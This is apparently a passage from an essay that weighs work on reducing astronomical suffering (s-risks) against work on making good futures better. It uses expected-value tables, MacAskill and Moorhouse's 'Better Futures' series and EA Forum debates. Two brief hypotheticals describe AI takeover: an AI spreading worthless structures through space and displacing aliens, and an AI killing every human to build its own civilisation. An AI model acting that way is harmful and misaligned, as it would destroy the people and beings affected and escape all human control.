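A ceiling on humanity's own contribution changes much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a view on which a common-sense utopia around one star already gets halfway to the ceiling. One way to include suffering is to subtract it from happiness and then apply the ceiling to the result. This makes a mostly great future fairly easy to reach. But a universe with vast and equal amounts of happiness and misery would be worth nothing, and adding one small utopia would make it mostly great, which seems absurd.

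The alternative is to cap the value of happiness and the disvalue of suffering separately. Suppose civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach and one star's worth of its resources goes to misery. The happiness contributes almost the maximum value of 1, and the misery subtracts about 0.5. On classical utilitarianism, the same misery reduces the future's value by two parts in 10²².

This second view fails the one-to-one test, so a classical utilitarian can't rely on its conclusions. It counts the first star of suffering as much as the first star of happiness, but in a huge civilisation, one more happy star adds almost nothing, while the first miserable one destroys half the value. The view therefore gives suffering enormous extra weight in the cases where s-risks arise.

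### Where futures worse than extinction go in the model

The two-factor model formally includes terrible futures, because *F* is an average and they lower it. Forethought counts an event as a failure to survive only if it nearly guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On classical utilitarianism, even a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way falls within that range. A permanent dystopia confined to Earth would too, so the model treats it like extinction. A dystopia that used much of the reachable universe to torture minds could have a value far below zero, in which case the model counts it as survival with a very bad *F*.

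Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) accordingly places s-risks under flourishing, and grants that they might be the top priority given some values and estimates of tractability. But the series concentrates on improving good futures, and Forethought assumes in its model that *F* is positive. Forethought also considers an AI that spreads worthless structures through space and displaces aliens who would have used that space well. The effect on the universe would be very negative, so Forethought redefines zero as the value of this outcome, and preventing AI takeover therefore still counts under survival.

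MacAskill says in a footnote that, taking moral uncertainty into account, he would give suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness. He still suspects that work on the best futures should generally take priority over work on s-risks, although he is "far from certain". He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. If he is right, a classical utilitarian, who gives suffering no extra weight, has even less reason to put s-risks first.

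### Adding one terrible future

To check this, let *q* be the probability of a terrible future, given survival, and let −*b* be its value. The other surviving futures have an average value of *g*. Then:

> *F* = (1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *b*

Suppose *g* is 10% of the best feasible future. The table compares the gains, in percentage points of *F*, from replacing the terrible future with an average one and from making all the other futures as good as the best.

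| Probability of the terrible future | Its badness, where the best future is worth 1 | *F* | Gain from removing it | Gain from perfecting the others | Perfecting the others is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9.9% | 0.11 | 89.9 | about 820 |
| 1% | 1 | 8.9% | 1.1 | 89.1 | 81 |
| 10% | 1 | −1% | 11 | 81 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 10 | −0.1% | 10.1 | 89.1 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 10 | −91% | 101 | 81 | 0.8 |

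A badness of 10 could reflect more intense suffering, which a symmetric view allows, or extra moral weight on suffering. Either way, at a 1% probability the good futures still offer almost nine times as much room for improvement. MacAskill's ranking therefore holds even with his extra weight on suffering, at least on scale. But the assumption that survival is good fails, because *F* falls just below zero.

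For an extra year of work, though, the total room matters less than how far the year moves each number. S-risk work does more good if:

> (fall in *q*) × (*b* + *g*) is greater than (1 − *q*) × (rise in *g*).

In the second row, cutting the probability of the terrible future by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the average value of all the other futures by 1.11 points. The factor of 81 arises because the average can rise by 90 points, while the probability can fall by only one.

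Most of those 90 points may be out of reach. If the best people could realistically do is raise *g* from 10% to 12%, improving the other futures would gain only about 2 points, less than twice the gain from removing the terrible future. S-risk work would then come first if it solved its problem just twice as fast as work on improving the other futures. The comparison depends on how much of the gap people today can close, which is what Forethought is least sure about.

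One of Forethought's own arguments also strengthens the case for s-risk work over extinction work. A world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone's work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance it did so in the badly run world. The expected value of the future they saved is then 1.9%, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds.

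Someone who prevents a terrible future may well be in the badly run world too, but that reduces the value of their work much less. If the terrible future is worth −1, the gain from preventing it drops only from 1.10 to about 1.02, because nearly all of the gain comes from avoiding misery.

### What threats do to a mediocre future

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that groups with different values will trade. For example, people who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians could have the other galaxies. They worry most about threats. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats, a classical utilitarian would still consider the future 98% as good as a perfect one. On a view that counts suffering 100 times as much as happiness, the same future would be worse than extinction.

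However, by their own account the future probably won't be close to perfect. Suppose the other 99% of resources achieve only a tenth of their potential, because nobody is trying to create happiness efficiently, and so contribute 9.9 points. People carrying out threats may be trying very hard to create suffering efficiently, so their 1% subtracts a full point. The total is then 8.9, which is 11% less than the 10 points there would be without threats. If threats took up 10% of resources, even a classical utilitarian would consider the future slightly worse than extinction.

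So the figure of two points understates how much harm threats could do on a symmetric view. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even at some sacrifice. The surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements that s-risk researchers study have the same purpose.

### Two debates on the EA Forum

Effective altruists had argued about survival and flourishing before the series came out. The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, in March 2025, asked whether an extra unit of effort does more good by lowering the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett explained in *Announcing* (2025) that users voted by placing their avatars on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

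MacAskill warned that the statement's wording would confuse people. "Extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AIs. If an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that wouldn't be extinction in this sense, so most work on AI safety counted as improving the future. He expected that few people who understood the statement would agree with it.

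The vote also can't show how many people favour s-risk work, because people who want to prevent mass misery, those who want to reach eutopia, and those who mainly want to stop an AI takeover would all be at the "disagree" end.

jackva, a forum user, thought the debate had little practical point because few projects predictably help with only one side. Another contributor agreed that some activities improve the future without making survival more likely, but thought they had less leverage than activities that do both. This is a fair criticism of the choice between survival and flourishing. It is weaker against the choice between s-risks and the best futures, since a surrogate goal does little to bring about eutopia and a plan for using distant galaxies well may do nothing to prevent torture.

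The forum returned to the subject in April 2026, when Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to question Moorhouse. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader objected that the series assumes a good future by default. The reader expected future people to be so different from us that the future would be neutral on average. Moorhouse agreed that the series doesn't discuss negative futures, but said he and MacAskill had left them out to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures unimportant or very unlikely.

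That is a reasonable way to write a series, but it leaves the comparison with s-risks to a footnote. The reader's pessimism would also weaken the case for working on survival more than the case for working on flourishing. If the future is neutral on average, survival is worth nothing to a classical utilitarian, while the gap between the average future and the best one is wider than it would be if the average future were good.

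Another reader accepted that the target was narrow but asked why anyone should aim at it if, according to the series, people will probably miss. This reader compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and preferred to improve the ship so that it reliably reaches somewhere good.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse replied that aiming for great futures is a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value. He didn't think people should take whatever action maximizes the chance of a great future, such as giving one person all the power and hoping for the best. He hoped that aiming high and making steady improvements would lead to similar actions in practice, since both count against concentrated power. The reader answered with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the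 ideal.

### Projects that serve both aims

The treatment of digital minds is the clearest project that both programmes share. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect digital minds to vastly outnumber biological ones. These minds might suffer if people own them and use them like other software, and even if they don't suffer, their lives might be far less happy than they could be. S-risk researchers care mostly about the suffering, while Forethought cares about both problems, but both groups need to know which AIs can feel and to give somebody a reason to protect them.

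Suppose basic legal protections cut the chance of the terrible future from 1% to 0.9% and raise the average value of the other futures from 10% to 10.2%. *F* then rises by about 0.31 percentage points, roughly a third from preventing misery and two thirds from happier lives. A classical utilitarian should count the whole amount, so a project like this can beat a pure s-risk project that prevents twice as much misery.

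The right protections for digital minds aren't obvious. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if digital minds could vote, they might soon control every election, because they could multiply much faster than humans. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance would see this as a disaster, but a classical utilitarian wouldn't mind who was in charge if everyone's lives went equally well either way.

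Forethought also wants to prevent dictatorships, give AIs good values and plan for the settlement of space. MacAskill's broader goal is "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can work out what the best futures are and steer towards them. He imagines viatopia as having little existential risk, many moral views and careful collective decisions. The indirect aims that Ajantaival recommends for reducing s-risks, such as wider moral concern and cooperative norms, would fit well with this goal.

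### When the aims conflict

The programmes differ on projects that improve the best futures without reducing the worst, such as research into which experiences are most valuable. If this research doubled the value of the happiest galaxies and changed nothing else, a classical utilitarian might consider it the best ever done, but someone working on s-risks would have no reason to fund it. A malicious group might even use the same knowledge to make suffering more intense.

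MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with much higher stakes. A cautious option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. On an unbounded view like classical utilitarianism, they value eutopia at 1, the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, extinction at 0 and the worst future at −1.

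The cautious option is then worth about 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. A classical utilitarian who maximizes expected value should choose the ambitious option, even though it carries a one in ten chance of the worst future anyone could realistically create. The cautious option would be better if suffering counted more than about 6.5 times as much as happiness, a figure within MacAskill's range of four to ten. It is also better, by 0.77 to 0.6, on a view that sets a ceiling and a matching floor on value, where the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8.

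Choosing the ambitious option would make s-risk work much more valuable to a classical utilitarian. Halving the chance of the worst future, even if extinction took its place, would add 0.05, which is as much as the entire cautious option is worth.
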